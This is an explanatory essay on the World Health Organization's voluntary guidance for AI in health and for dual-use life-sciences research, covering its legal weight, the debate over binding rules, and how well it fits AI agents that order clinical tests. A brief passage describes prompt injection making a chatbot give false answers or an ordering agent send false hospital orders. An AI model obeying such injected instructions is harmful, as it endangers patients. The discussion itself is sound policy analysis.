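# Criticism and influence of the World Health Organization's guidance on AI and dual-use research

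## What WHO has published and what legal weight it has

Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, has issued two sets of documents on science and technology that can do harm as well as good. One set concerns artificial intelligence (AI) in health care and health research. The other concerns dual-use research, which is intended to do good but has results, methods or materials that others could use to cause harm. A standard example is an experiment that shows how a virus becomes more transmissible, which can help people plan vaccines but could also help an attacker. All of the documents are voluntary. Health-law scholars, campaigners, clinicians and biosecurity analysts disagree about whether voluntary guidance is enough, whether it keeps up with AI models, and whether it should be part of a wider UN system.

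### The guidance on AI for health

In September 2019 WHO's Director-General appointed an expert group on AI, with specialists in ethics, digital technology, law and human rights and some members from health ministries. The group's first major product was *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, published in June 2021 after eighteen months of deliberation, according to WHO. It is meant for governments, companies that develop AI, and the health services that use it. It centres on six principles that the experts agreed on by consensus. The short explanations here draw on BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* (2025), a summary from an Italian website on law and the life sciences.

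1. Protect autonomy: patients make informed decisions, and health professionals keep real oversight of decisions that AI supports.
2. Promote human well-being, human safety and the public interest: developers test a system rigorously in real clinical conditions.
3. Ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility: clinicians, and patients where relevant, can understand how a system works and what it produces.
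4. Foster responsibility and accountability: it is clear who answers for a system, and people whom it harms have a remedy.
5. Ensure inclusiveness and equity: the data and the design reflect diverse populations.
6. Promote AI that is responsive and sustainable: someone keeps monitoring the system and adapts it as clinical needs change.

Sources differ on how firmly these principles apply. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, a 2026 article, presents them as duties that clinicians and programmers must observe. WHO's own *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) describes them more mildly, as "for consideration in the policies and practices" of governments, developers and providers.

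The second document, *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health*, followed in October 2023. WHO wrote it mainly for the agencies that approve medical products for sale. In a statement of 19 October, WHO warned that AI technologies were "being rapidly deployed". Pink Sheet covered the statement for the drug industry in *WHO Calls For Countries To Regulate Use Of AI In Medicine*. The document groups a regulator's concerns under six headings: documentation and transparency, risk management over the whole life of a product, validation for the intended use, data quality, privacy, and collaboration between the parties. These are more practical than the 2021 principles, because a regulator can ask which patients supplied the data but cannot easily inspect a product for "equity".

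In January 2024 WHO added guidance on large multi-modal models (LMMs), its term for generative AI models that accept several kinds of input, such as text and images, and produce varied output. WHO also applies the guidance to models that handle only text, such as those behind the first chatbots. WHO says the guidance is meant to help its Member States map the benefits and risks of these models and develop policies for them.

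WHO organised the guidance around three stages in the life of a model. A developer, often a large technology company, trains a general-purpose model. A provider then adapts it, for instance by training it further or building it into software. Finally, a deployer, such as a hospital or a health ministry, uses the product. For each stage, WHO considered which risks arise, who is best placed to deal with them and what governments should do. WHO says, for example, that developers should assess the effects on data protection and pay fair wages to the workers who label data. Governments should assign an agency to assess and approve LMMs for health. Deployers should keep the models out of unsuitable settings and warn users of known errors.

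The guidance contains more than 40 recommendations, according to *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*, an article in the medical laboratory trade magazine MLO. One recommendation, typical in its level of detail, is that when an LMM is deployed on a large scale, governments should require independent third parties to audit it and assess its impact, including on data protection and human rights. The auditors should publish their findings and break down the results by type of user, such as by age, race or disability. A legislator could start drafting a law from this, but would still have to define "large scale" and decide what happens to a company that fails the audit.

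Other passages offer options. On liability, WHO suggested that governments could presume the model caused the harm, so that an injured patient would not have to prove it. They might also consider strict liability, which does not require the injured person to prove fault, or a compensation fund that pays out regardless of fault. WHO did not choose between these options, but it noted that strict liability could discourage the use of more sophisticated models.

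WHO promised in the 2024 text to update the guidance as the technology developed. The guidance is now often dated 2025, but there is little sign that its content changed. BioDiritto lists it under 2025 and highlights three concerns that are already in the 2024 version: unreliable medical information, misinformation, and the need for human oversight. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, a 2026 review article, also dates the guidance to 2025 and mentions no revision, and WHO's page on the expert group still introduces it with the opening words of the 2024 text. WHO may have made small corrections, but until someone documents a substantive change, it is reasonable to treat the 2025 reissue as the 2024 guidance with a new date.

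WHO published the latest text in its AI set, *Artificial intelligence-related health research*, on 21 July 2026 and announced it on 21 September. The report is meant mainly for researchers and research ethics committees, the independent panels that review studies on human beings before they begin, but also for health ministries, funders, regulators, journals and companies. It covers research that uses AI to analyse health data, research that uses AI as a tool (to design a study or find participants, for example), and research on AI products themselves. It leaves drug discovery to a separate WHO report.

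WHO gave several reasons why the existing committees may not cope. An AI study can lead to a commercial product in as little as 12 months, whereas a drug can take a decade or longer. People with no training in research ethics can do AI research. National rules may also exempt a study of anonymised public data from review, even when its results could be biased against some group of patients. Widening the committees' remit could overwhelm them, so WHO proposed that funders, journals, regulators and the bodies that control access to health data share the work.

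The proposals are detailed. Committees could require researchers to submit an environmental assessment that estimates an AI system's carbon and water footprint at full scale. Researchers should disclose which AI tools they used and how, including the prompts they gave generative models. A country with little AI research could set up one specialised national committee or share a regional one with its neighbours. Yet WHO called all of these "considerations" and "merely a starting point", and left it to the organisations that maintain the international ethics standards, such as the World Medical Association, to revise them.

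### The guidance on dual-use research

WHO's main document on this subject is the *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* of September 2022 (the Framework). It covers biorisk, the risk of harm from biological agents or knowledge, whether by accident, through inadvertent misuse or deliberately. The Framework sets out nine values and principles, a six-step approach to putting them into practice, and separate checklists for governments, research institutions, funders, publishers and other groups.

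Its central recommendation is that countries base biorisk management on three pillars, which WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* lists as laboratory biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and the oversight of dual-use research. Biosafety protects people and the environment from accidents with dangerous organisms, and biosecurity protects the organisms from theft and misuse. Oversight of dual-use research is needed because a laboratory with good biosafety and biosecurity can still cause harm by publishing a method that makes a pathogen more dangerous. Someone therefore has to review the research itself, preferably before it starts.

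The Framework is less specific than the audit recommendation for LMMs. WHO describes it as a starting point that should inform national approaches, so each government must decide which experiments need review, who reviews them and what powers the reviewers have. WHO also asks governments to take a "One Health" view, which treats the health of people, animals and ecosystems together, so the Framework also covers pathogens that threaten only cattle or crops.

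To help with this work, WHO set up an advisory group of 20 members, appointed for two years. They come from fields such as virology, biosafety, international law and public health, and they serve in a personal capacity, which means they may not take instructions from any government. The group advises WHO on biorisks, gaps in current practice and priorities, but it has no authority over laboratories or states. It can also advise on a reporting mechanism if WHO requests it.

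Accounts of the group's first meeting differ. WHO has published a report of an inaugural meeting held on 24 January 2024, and it lists a meeting in Geneva on 16–18 April separately. A photo caption in *Building Trust Through Transparency in Biorisk Management* (Madad and Lentzos, 2024) describes the April meeting as the first, and Syra Madad is a member of the group. The group met at least three more times, in June and October 2024 and in January 2025.

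WHO has since taken the Framework to particular professions. On 30 September 2025 it brought together representatives of major journal publishers, editors and a preprint publisher, and WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarises the discussion. The participants compared ways of spotting risky papers, such as asking authors to declare possible dangers at submission.

Different parts of WHO produced the two sets of documents, but the subjects overlap, and the advisory group's remit includes AI among the fields that bear on the life sciences. WHO's *Launch of TArGET Health* (2026) describes a newer tool for assessing emerging health technologies in general. WHO developed it with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, and scheduled its online release for 10 November 2026. The tool guides users through a structured discussion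 of what a technology might do and which forms of governance would suit it. The intended users include governments, researchers and civil society groups that lack a process of their own.

### What WHO can make binding

None of these texts is law. WHO's *Constitution*, in force since 7 April 1948, does give lawmaking powers to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of all Member States.

Article 19 allows the Assembly to adopt, by a two-thirds vote, a convention or agreement on any matter within WHO's competence. The convention binds a country only after that country has accepted it through its own constitutional process, so a government that votes in favour may still fail to get the text through its parliament. Article 20 requires each member to take action on the question of acceptance within 18 months of adoption, though it need not accept. The Assembly used Article 19 for the Framework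 Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003 and again for the Pandemic Agreement in 2025.

Article 21 allows the Assembly to adopt regulations. Under Article 22, these take effect for every member after due notice, except those that tell the Director-General within a set period that they reject them or have reservations, so a country that does nothing is bound. The best-known example is the International Health Regulations, which cover disease outbreaks and other cross-border health emergencies and were last amended by the Assembly in 2024.

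The drawback of regulations is their narrow scope. Article 21 limits them to five subjects:

- quarantine and other measures against the international spread of disease
- the naming of diseases, causes of death and public health practices
- standards for diagnostic procedures for international use
- standards for the safety, purity and potency of biological, pharmaceutical and similar products in international trade
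- the advertising and labelling of those products

An AI system that reads X-rays might come under diagnostic procedures. It is harder to see where a general-purpose chatbot or the advance review of a virology experiment would fit.

The Assembly can also make recommendations under Article 23 on any matter within WHO's competence. Members have no duty to follow them, but the recommendations carry political weight because governments adopted them, and Article 62 requires members to report each year on what they have done about them.

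Technical guidance ranks below all three. The secretariat (the Director-General and staff) can issue it without a vote of the Assembly. For the 2024 guidance on LMMs, two WHO officials led the work, a consultant was the lead writer, and the expert group oversaw the drafting. Member States, ethics committees and researchers asked for the 2026 report on research ethics, but their request did not commit them to its contents. Governments do not formally accept technical guidance, so ignoring it does not break a commitment.

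WHO's use of the word "normative" can obscure the legal status of its guidance. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* refers to "normative technical guidance", and WHO also calls the Framework "normative". Here the word means that a text proposes a standard of conduct, not that anyone is legally obliged to meet it.

Lawyers call guidelines, declarations and recommendations like these soft law because they carry authority but create no legal duty. Countries can still make them binding. WHO points out that most countries have adopted the main international ethical standards for research on human beings through laws or regulatory provisions. Those standards include the Declaration of Helsinki, which comes from the World Medical Association, a federation of doctors' associations with no power to legislate. WHO's guidance on AI and dual-use research can gain legal force in the same way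 in any country whose parliament or regulator writes it into its own rules.

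## Binding rules, voluntary guidance or a wider UN system

If WHO's guidance becomes law only where a parliament or regulator adopts it, how well patients are protected depends on their country. Some critics conclude that WHO should make binding rules itself. Many scholars of global health law defend voluntary guidance, at least as part of the answer. Meanwhile, the UN has begun to set up arrangements for AI in which WHO is only one participant.

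### The case for law

The most ambitious proposal is from the legal scholar Rabaï Bouderhem, in a March 2024 article in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*. Bouderhem wants Member States to amend the International Health Regulations (IHR) to cover AI, with European Union law as the model, and to give WHO coercive powers. The IHR are an attractive starting point because they had 197 parties at the end of 2025, and an amendment takes effect for every party that does not object in time. A country with no AI law, and no agency able to write one, would get rules without having to draft them.

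Privacy International, a campaign group based in London, argued more modestly that, in its experience, "ethical guidance does not replace the need for adequate legislation", backed by enforcement. WHO had asked the group to review the 2021 guidance, and *Our analysis of the WHO report on Ethics and Governance* appeared a month after the guidance did. The group mostly praised the guidance, and liked WHO's emphasis on human rights and its frankness about biased data and the market power of large companies. But it thought the effect would depend on whether governments and health services were willing to act.

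Public procurement illustrates Privacy International's concern. When a government buys an AI system from a company that also runs and maintains it, officials may know too little to supervise the company and may find it hard to change supplier. The contract may also leave people with no remedy when something goes wrong. Ethical principles can discourage such terms, but it takes a law on public contracts to forbid them. Privacy International also wanted a human rights impact assessment for every AI application in health care, and regulators who were prepared to ban some applications. It cited no hospital or ministry that had ignored WHO's principles, but these had been published only a month earlier, leaving little time for such cases to emerge.

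Privacy International also complained that WHO had warned against "techno-optimism" without challenging the assumption that AI makes health care more efficient, for which the group saw little evidence in 2021. There is more evidence about medical AI now, but accuracy does not guarantee efficiency. An accurate screening tool can still raise costs if it leads to many more follow-up tests. The assumption also affects what a law should require. Legislators who take the savings for granted will ask critics to prove harm instead of asking the seller to prove a benefit first.

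*From Bench to Bedside*, a 2025 article on the regulation of medical AI, makes a related criticism of WHO's 2023 document for regulators. It credits WHO with a detailed approach to risks such as cybersecurity and biased algorithms, but finds no patient-focused mechanisms for accountability and redress. WHO's 2024 guidance on LMMs does discuss compensation, but only as a set of options.

WHO does not claim that guidance is enough. Its European office has warned that patients and health workers lack basic legal safety nets, according to UN News' *UN calls for legal safeguards for AI in healthcare* (2025). There is little dispute, then, that countries need laws on medical AI, but whether WHO could or should write them is a harder question.

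### What the International Health Regulations could cover

Bouderhem's proposal is limited by Article 21 of WHO's Constitution, which allows regulations on only five subjects. The IHR rest on the first, procedures to prevent the international spread of disease. AI that searches news and laboratory reports for signs of an outbreak would clearly fall under that subject, but AI that looks for breast cancer would not, because the disease does not spread between countries.

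The Assembly could instead use its power to set standards for diagnostic procedures. That would probably require separate regulations, since the IHR's stated purpose is to deal with the international spread of disease. Article 21 also allows standards for the "safety, purity and potency" of "biological, pharmaceutical and similar products", but these are terms for drugs and vaccines. An argument that software for setting insulin doses is a "similar product" would be strained.

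Some lawyers read the Assembly's powers broadly. In *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, Phelan and Gostin (2025) argue that the 2024 amendments offer "compelling evidence of a broad interpretation", since governments used the IHR to deal with matters such as finance and fair access to medical products. Gostin sat on the WHO committee that reviewed the amendments, and Phelan advised Member States. Even on their reading, the power covers only preventing, preparing for and responding to the international spread of disease. This would support the oversight of dual-use research more than it would support Bouderhem's argument, because an experiment that makes a virus more transmissible could cause an international outbreak and a biased triage tool could not.

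The history of the 2024 amendments also suggests how long an AI amendment might take. The United States proposed a package of changes in January 2022. That May the Assembly could agree only on technical changes, chiefly shorter deadlines for future amendments. Governments then submitted more than 300 proposals. Phelan and Gostin describe talks that were close to collapse before the Assembly adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024, the last day of its session. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, three years and eight months after the American proposal. The process took this long even though the amendments concerned pandemics, a core subject of the IHR, and were negotiated in the aftermath of COVID-19.

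The amendments introduced a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the IHR. None of them deals with AI. The most closely related provisions allow digital vaccination certificates and make dealing with misinformation one of the capacities that countries must develop.

Eleven countries rejected the amendments, including the United States, where several of the largest AI developers are based. Five of them (Austria, the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands) were members of the EU, whose law Bouderhem would use as the model. Seven of the eleven said they needed parliamentary approval first, so they may still accept the amendments. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political objections. President Donald Trump has also ordered the United States to leave WHO, but leaving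 does not by itself end the country's participation in the IHR. Any country could reject an AI amendment in the same way.

The coercive powers Bouderhem proposes would be even harder to obtain. The IHR impose some duties, such as requiring a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. But WHO cannot issue fines, and if it considers a country's travel restrictions unjustified, it can only ask the country to reconsider them. Countries in dispute must first try to settle the matter between themselves, and arbitration requires their consent. During the talks on the 2024 amendments, the United States and the EU wanted a stronger way to check compliance, but governments settled on a committee that is "facilitative and consultative in nature only".

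The International Health Regulations (IHR) oblige governments to report outbreaks but set no penalty for hiding them. *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era*, a review article on pandemic preparedness, states that reporting under the IHR "remains ultimately voluntary", which is legally inaccurate but a fair description of the lack of consequences.

The EU, unlike WHO, can enforce its rules on AI. Its AI Act of 2024 applies directly to companies in 27 countries, authorities can fine those that break it, and the European Commission can take a government to the EU's court. WHO could copy the Act's rules, but to create similar institutions it would need a new treaty or an amendment to its Constitution. An amendment requires acceptance by two-thirds of Member States, which can take decades. According to WHO's edition of the Constitution, an amendment to Article 7 that the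 Assembly adopted in 1965 has not yet come into force.

A separate convention on AI and health, under Article 19, would be a more natural route, because a convention can deal with any health matter. The obvious precedent, WHO's tobacco convention, is not entirely encouraging. Sekalala and Masud (2021), in *Soft Law Possibilities in Global Health Law*, point out that it took governments more than a decade to negotiate, leaves countries wide discretion in its wording, and gives poorer countries no money to carry it out. Tobacco companies then used trade and investment treaties to challenge national laws, and large technology companies could attempt the same. Still, a binding treaty on AI is possible, since the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened one for signature in September 2024, although it is not specific to health.

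### The case for voluntary guidance

Soft law has advantages besides being easier to agree on. A treaty binds governments, which must then pass laws to control companies. WHO's guidance on LMMs could address developers and hospitals directly, and they can act on it without waiting for a ministry. This is useful for AI because companies control much of what WHO wants to change, from model testing to the pay of data labellers.

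Voluntary guidance is also easier to revise. A proposed amendment to the IHR must reach governments at least four months before the Assembly that considers it. If the Assembly adopts the amendment, it enters into force twelve months after the Director-General's formal notice. WHO's staff can change technical guidance without these steps, though they are not always quick, and the 2021 guidance took eighteen months.

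Sekalala and Masud give the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011 as a good example of what soft law can achieve. Indonesia had withheld its avian flu samples because it was concerned that it would gain too little from research on them. Governments responded with the framework, a voluntary arrangement under which countries share samples and receive benefits in return. It works partly through contracts, which bind the manufacturers that sign them. A hospital could use the same method for AI by writing WHO's recommendation on independent audits into its purchase contracts. This would not require a new law, and it would meet part of Privacy International's concern about procurement, at least where the buyer has enough bargaining power to insist.

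Soft law can also prepare the way for a treaty. The Assembly passed 17 non-binding resolutions on tobacco between 1970 and 1988, before adopting the convention in 2003. The resolutions may have built agreement while the politics were still difficult. But the convention came 33 years after the first resolution, which is a discouraging timetable for a technology that changes every few months.

Voluntary rules can fail. Sekalala and Masud, who broadly favour soft law, say that WHO's code on the international recruitment of health workers has had little effect on what countries do. They blame its ambiguous wording and lack of binding obligations. If they are right, WHO's six ethical principles for AI are weaker than its more specific recommendations, because a ministry can claim to "ensure equity" without changing anything, while it is easy to check whether it has published an audit.

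Meier, Finch and Habibi (2025), in *Global Health Law*, conclude that the COVID-19 pandemic revealed the limits of soft law and led governments to seek binding reforms. But Gostin, Meier and colleagues (2024), in *The World Health Organization was born as a normative agency*, describe failures of both voluntary and binding rules. Governments ignored WHO's recommendations and resisted voluntary schemes to share vaccines and other tools. China also delayed its reports to WHO although the IHR required prompt notification, and other governments took measures that violated the IHR. The pandemic is therefore evidence against rules without enforcement, whether or not they are binding, and an AI chapter in the IHR could fail too if it isn't enforced.

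The scholars disagree less than the labels "hard law" and "soft law" suggest. Meier and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, as do Sekalala and Masud. But Meier, Finch and Habibi co-wrote the 2024 article with Gostin, and Gostin and Meier edited the journal column in which Sekalala and Masud wrote. Their agreement therefore carries less weight than it would if the groups had worked independently.

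Sekalala and Masud suggest strengthening voluntary rules by measuring whether countries follow them. The UN's AIDS programme, for instance, uses indicators to track how countries respond to the epidemic, and WHO could do something similar for AI. The Assembly could also adopt the most important parts of the guidance as a formal recommendation under Article 23, which would require countries to report each year. This seems more realistic than coercive powers, and it would produce evidence of whether the guidance works.

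### Acting through the wider UN

Medical AI raises issues that a health agency cannot handle alone, such as technical standards, patents and the power of technology companies. The Global Initiative on AI for Health, launched in 2023, brings WHO together with two other UN agencies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) deals with technical standards and connectivity, and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) deals with patents, trade secrets and similar rights. WHO contributes its guidance on safety and ethics.

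In July 2026 the three agencies presented joint guidelines at a UN summit in Geneva. These appear to be the publication that WIPO lists as *AI-enabled Health Innovation and IP*, a practical guide to intellectual property, commercialisation and health data, with company case studies. The guidelines are entirely non-binding, according to Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines*. They advise developers to patent their technical methods and keep their datasets as trade secrets. To help poorer countries, they recommend charging lower prices there and dividing licences by market, so that a company can keep exclusive sales in rich markets while a local partner makes the same product elsewhere.

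These suggestions are useful, but they address developers' commercial problems more than patients' legal ones. They may also conflict with WHO's earlier advice that regulators should check the quality of a developer's data and that auditors of large LMM deployments should publish their findings. A company that treats its dataset as a trade secret could still show it to a regulator in confidence, but outside researchers would find it harder to check for bias. The agencies do ask developers to share results on how well a product performs in different populations, which would partly solve this problem.

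The assumption that AI brings efficiency, which troubled Privacy International, also came up at the summit. John Fairhurst of the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, explained AI's appeal to governments with tight budgets by saying that "what countries are looking for is efficiencies". Health Policy Watch notes that this budget pressure is leading health systems to adopt largely unregulated tools.

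ITU's technical standards might eventually give the initiative some indirect legal force. They are voluntary, but under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must generally use relevant international standards as a basis for their own product rules. A precise standard for testing diagnostic software could therefore influence national law in a way that a broad ethical principle could not. The July guidelines have no such effect, and for now the initiative only adds coordination.

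Two newer UN bodies, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, also cannot make law. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and assesses research on the technology's opportunities and risks. Its reports are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, with its first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military uses of AI. It does not single out health care or biology, but the panel's remit is wide enough to include them. If the panel found that a type of AI model made it easier to produce a dangerous virus, no government would have a duty to respond. The finding could still influence WHO's advisory group on dual-use research, which has no comparable resources for studying AI.

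The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the only binding agreement on this subject, and it covers only part of it. Its parties may not make or keep germs and toxins as weapons, and each must take measures to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. It is broad enough to cover a weapon designed with the help of AI. But the convention does not specify which civilian experiments a government should review in advance, a gap that WHO's Framework is meant to fill.

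The convention also has no verification system. Negotiations to create one failed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft, and in 2022 the parties set up a working group to consider the matter again. The problem is partly technical, since the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. AI makes verification harder because inspectors visiting a laboratory may learn nothing about a design stored on a computer elsewhere. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

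Several of these mandates could apply to an AI model that designs proteins. WHO's Framework encourages research institutions and funders to consider how someone might misuse the work. The UN panel can study the risk as long as the use is not military. The Global Initiative can advise a developer on licensing the model for medical use. The Biological Weapons Convention applies if someone uses the model to make a weapon. However, none of these arrangements expressly requires the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities before release.

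Governments have long disagreed about the boundary between public health and weapons control. When the United States accepted the IHR, it declared that the duty to notify WHO included deliberate releases of biological agents. Iran objected that most countries in the negotiations had rejected this interpretation, partly to keep WHO from duplicating the work of other organisations. Under the IHR, a government must share information about an unusual outbreak whatever its origin, so WHO may be among the first to learn of an attack. But WHO has no mandate to rule on whether a country has broken the Biological Weapons Convention, and the convention has no inspectorate.

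## Whether the guidance keeps up with AI models

WHO can revise its guidance without a vote of governments, so the guidance should be able to keep up with the technology better than a treaty could. But WHO has mostly added new texts instead of revising old ones. How much this matters depends on which parts of the advice are based on what AI could do when WHO wrote them.

### WHO's texts and the models they describe

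WHO published its six principles in June 2021, seventeen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. WHO later acknowledged that in 2021 there was no evidence that generative AI would be widely available so soon. Its guidance on large multimodal models followed in January 2024, fourteen months after ChatGPT's release, which is quick for a UN agency. But the guidance mostly describes the models of 2023, such as GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2, a medical model that Google was still developing.

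Some of its factual statements therefore describe AI models only as they were when it was written. WHO reported that most LMMs operated only in English, that doctors had to heavily edit a model's draft replies to patients, and that language models in one study invented material in 3% to 27% of their summaries. A health ministry reading the guidance in late 2026 should treat these as findings about past models. WHO expected companies to release "successively more powerful" models, but the 2025 reissue does not seem to have updated these passages.

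Outdated facts affect some recommendations more than others. The advice to pay data workers a living wage holds whatever a model's error rate. Outdated facts affect the advice to keep LMMs out of unsuitable settings more, because a hospital has to know how a model fails to decide where it is unsuitable. Relying on figures from 2023 could make the hospital too cautious, or could make it careless if staff stop checking a model that now makes fewer mistakes.

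In *Large multi-modal models* (*Croatian Medical Journal*, 2024), Sonicki objected to WHO's definition of AI as the ability of algorithms to learn from data so that they can do a task without a person programming every step. Sonicki argued that this describes machine learning, which is only one part of AI. Other parts include robotics and systems that reason from logical rules. Taken literally, WHO's definition excludes a symptom checker that follows a decision tree written by doctors, although such a program can also send a patient to the wrong place for care.

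Sonicki also found the term "LMM" ambiguous. Statisticians already use "multimodal" for data with several peaks, and AI researchers had not fully accepted the new abbreviation. It was also unclear whether ChatGPT counted as an LMM. Sonicki classes a chatbot that handles only text as a large language model, which becomes an LMM when it can also take in images, as GPT-4V does.

WHO had partly dealt with this by applying its guidance to text-only models as well. It also uses "LMM" and "general-purpose foundation model" interchangeably, which makes "LMM" a very loose term. WHO even applies it to ESMFold, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. A loose term is workable in voluntary guidance, but a parliament that copied it into a law would need a more precise definition, because companies would have a reason to dispute it. Sonicki still considered the guidance "useful and ahead of its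 time", and thought LMMs should get the same scrutiny as a new drug.

### A worked example: an agent that orders tests

AI agents are a harder test for the guidance than chatbots because they pursue a goal over many steps and can act as well as answer. Suppose a clinic in 2026 uses an agent to see patients before the doctor does. One component questions the patient, another proposes diagnoses, and a third chooses and orders blood tests and scans through the hospital's computer system.

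This clinic is invented, but researchers have described similar designs for intensive care, radiology and other work. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 articles on systems in which several AI agents share a task. It identifies seven ethical problems, including errors that spread from one agent to the next and doctors who come to rely too much on the system.

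WHO partly foresaw such agents. In 2024 it expected LMMs to schedule tests and prepare prescriptions, but it listed this under clerical work. Choosing a test is a clinical decision, because an unnecessary CT scan exposes a patient to radiation and omitting a needed one can delay a diagnosis.

Several of WHO's recommendations apply to the clinic's agent as they stand:

- A regulator should assess and approve it. WHO quotes one regulator's view that an LMM adapted for medical purposes is likely to be a medical device, in which case the company would have to prove that it works.
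- Before approval, the clinic should use it only in an authorised clinical trial. A government could also allow a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised test in real clinics.
- The independent audits that WHO wants for large deployments could find out, for example, whether the agent orders fewer scans for older people with the same symptoms.
- An injured patient should be able to claim compensation even if it is difficult to say who was at fault.

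The recommendation on compensation is more useful for an agent than for a chatbot. Suppose the component that questions patients fails to record that someone takes a blood thinner. The diagnostic component treats the record as complete, and the ordering component leaves out a test that the patient needed. Xie and colleagues point out that such a failure may be impossible to trace to one component or one company. A no-fault compensation fund would avoid this problem. A presumption that the AI caused the harm would help less, because the proposed EU directive from which WHO took the idea still required the patient to show that someone had breached a relevant duty. The European Commission has since withdrawn the proposal.

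Other recommendations need to be reinterpreted for agents. WHO wants developers to design LMMs for "well-defined tasks", but an agent that accepts any patient complaint has no such task. According to Xie and colleagues, existing regulation has the same weakness because it mostly assumes static, single-purpose systems. The recommendation makes more sense if it applies to each action separately. A clinic could let the agent draft notes by itself, require a doctor to confirm its interpretation of the symptoms, and allow risky tests only on a doctor's explicit order. The review calls this "tiered autonomy". It adds that the system should call in a person when its components produce conflicting results or its confidence falls below a set level.

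Transparency also requires different information when several models exchange messages. WHO suggests that regulators see a model's source code, data inputs and weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), but these reveal little about the exchanges. Even a regulator who can interpret each component may be unable to trace how the system reached its final decision, a problem that Xie and colleagues call "compound opacity". The regulator would need a log of what each component received and produced, its confidence level, which component used the result, and whether a person overruled it. WHO asks for "ongoing operational disclosures", which could include such a log, but the only example it gives is technical documentation.

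WHO's division of responsibility between developers, providers and deployers still works fairly well. If a clinic connects agents from two companies, it becomes a provider as well as a deployer. WHO recognises that one organisation can have several roles, and it would impose a heavier regulatory burden on a provider whose product departs substantially from the original model. But a small clinic might not realise that connecting two products had changed its duties.

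WHO also wants people to know when AI generated the text they are reading. But an AI agent may order a blood test without the patient ever reading the order, so the clinic would have to disclose the agent's actions as well as the text it generates. Xie and colleagues recommend that the consent process explain how much the system does by itself.

The most serious gap is that none of WHO's recommendations specifies which actions an AI system may take without a person's approval, or requires that staff be able to reverse them. WHO mentions that impact assessments can help keep humans "in the loop", but a doctor who approves two hundred orders in a morning is in the loop without having much control. Xie and colleagues cite research in which people working with a team-like AI system misjudged how far to trust it, so their supervision risked becoming a formality.

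WHO also does not ask auditors to examine how components interact, even though each could pass its own test and still fail when combined with the others. In 2024 WHO warned of "prompt injection", in which an outsider feeds a model instructions that make it misbehave, and noted that there was no known solution. Such an attack may cause a chatbot to give a user a false answer, or the clinic's agent to send the hospital false orders. WHO recommends security requirements for developers and training for staff, but it sets no limits on which hospital systems an LMM may access.

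The argument for these gaps relies more on reasoning than on records of harm. Eight of the 21 articles in Xie and colleagues' review were themselves reviews, and the articles differed too much to compare directly. The review gives no figure for how often multi-agent systems injure patients. It is good evidence of what specialists worry about but weaker evidence of how much the omissions in WHO's guidance matter in practice.

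### Whether principles age more slowly than rules

WHO argues that its principles last even when the technology changes. In its 2024 guidance, it maintained that the 2021 principles "remain relevant" to LMMs but accepted that new gaps would appear. Xie and colleagues lend this some support. They link WHO's values of transparency, autonomy and equity to the problems of multi-agent systems, and they credit WHO with calling for audits and continuing oversight. For specific duties, such as keeping logs, they turn to the EU's AI Act.

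The clinic example only partly supports WHO's defence. "Protect autonomy" still means that people should remain in control of the clinic's medical decisions, but the principle has lasted partly because it leaves open whether two hundred quick approvals amount to control.

Some of WHO's detailed advice has lasted just as well. Published audits, clinical trials before routine use and compensation for injured patients all make sense for the agent, because they concern what companies and hospitals owe to other people. The advice that has dated makes assumptions about the technology, for instance that a model has a defined task or that its output is text for someone to read. WHO could therefore keep its detailed duties and move the technical assumptions into an annex that it revises every year. Keeping only broad principles would make the guidance last longer but would make it less useful to a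 hospital.

### AI and biological risk

The main text of WHO's guidance on LMMs does not discuss whether these models could help someone cause biological harm, though it covers false information, bias, privacy, cyberattacks, job losses and the water that data centres use. It also covers the use of LMMs in research, including the design of new drug compounds, but there it lists risks such as invented references and a bias towards research from rich countries. WHO left other concerns about AI in drug development to a separate publication.

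WHO's guidance on LMMs differs in outlook from its guidance on dual-use research, as its treatment of ESMFold shows. WHO regretted that a technology company had closed the team behind the model, which had produced a database of more than 600 million protein structures. It was concerned that commercial pressure might deprive the public of a valuable scientific service. That concern is reasonable, but the guidance on LMMs does not address whether a powerful biological tool could be misused, which someone applying the guidance on dual-use research would also consider.

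WHO's two sets of guidance could lead a government in different directions on openness. WHO recommends that governments require foundation models built with public money to be "widely accessible", as many already do for publicly funded research. It acknowledges that people can misuse open models and suggests developing the next generation in public facilities under controlled conditions. But it does not mention biological models as a possible exception. A committee reviewing a publicly funded model trained on data about dangerous viruses might well want to restrict access, since nobody can recall a model once others have copied its weights. WHO has not explained whether wide access or restriction should take priority.

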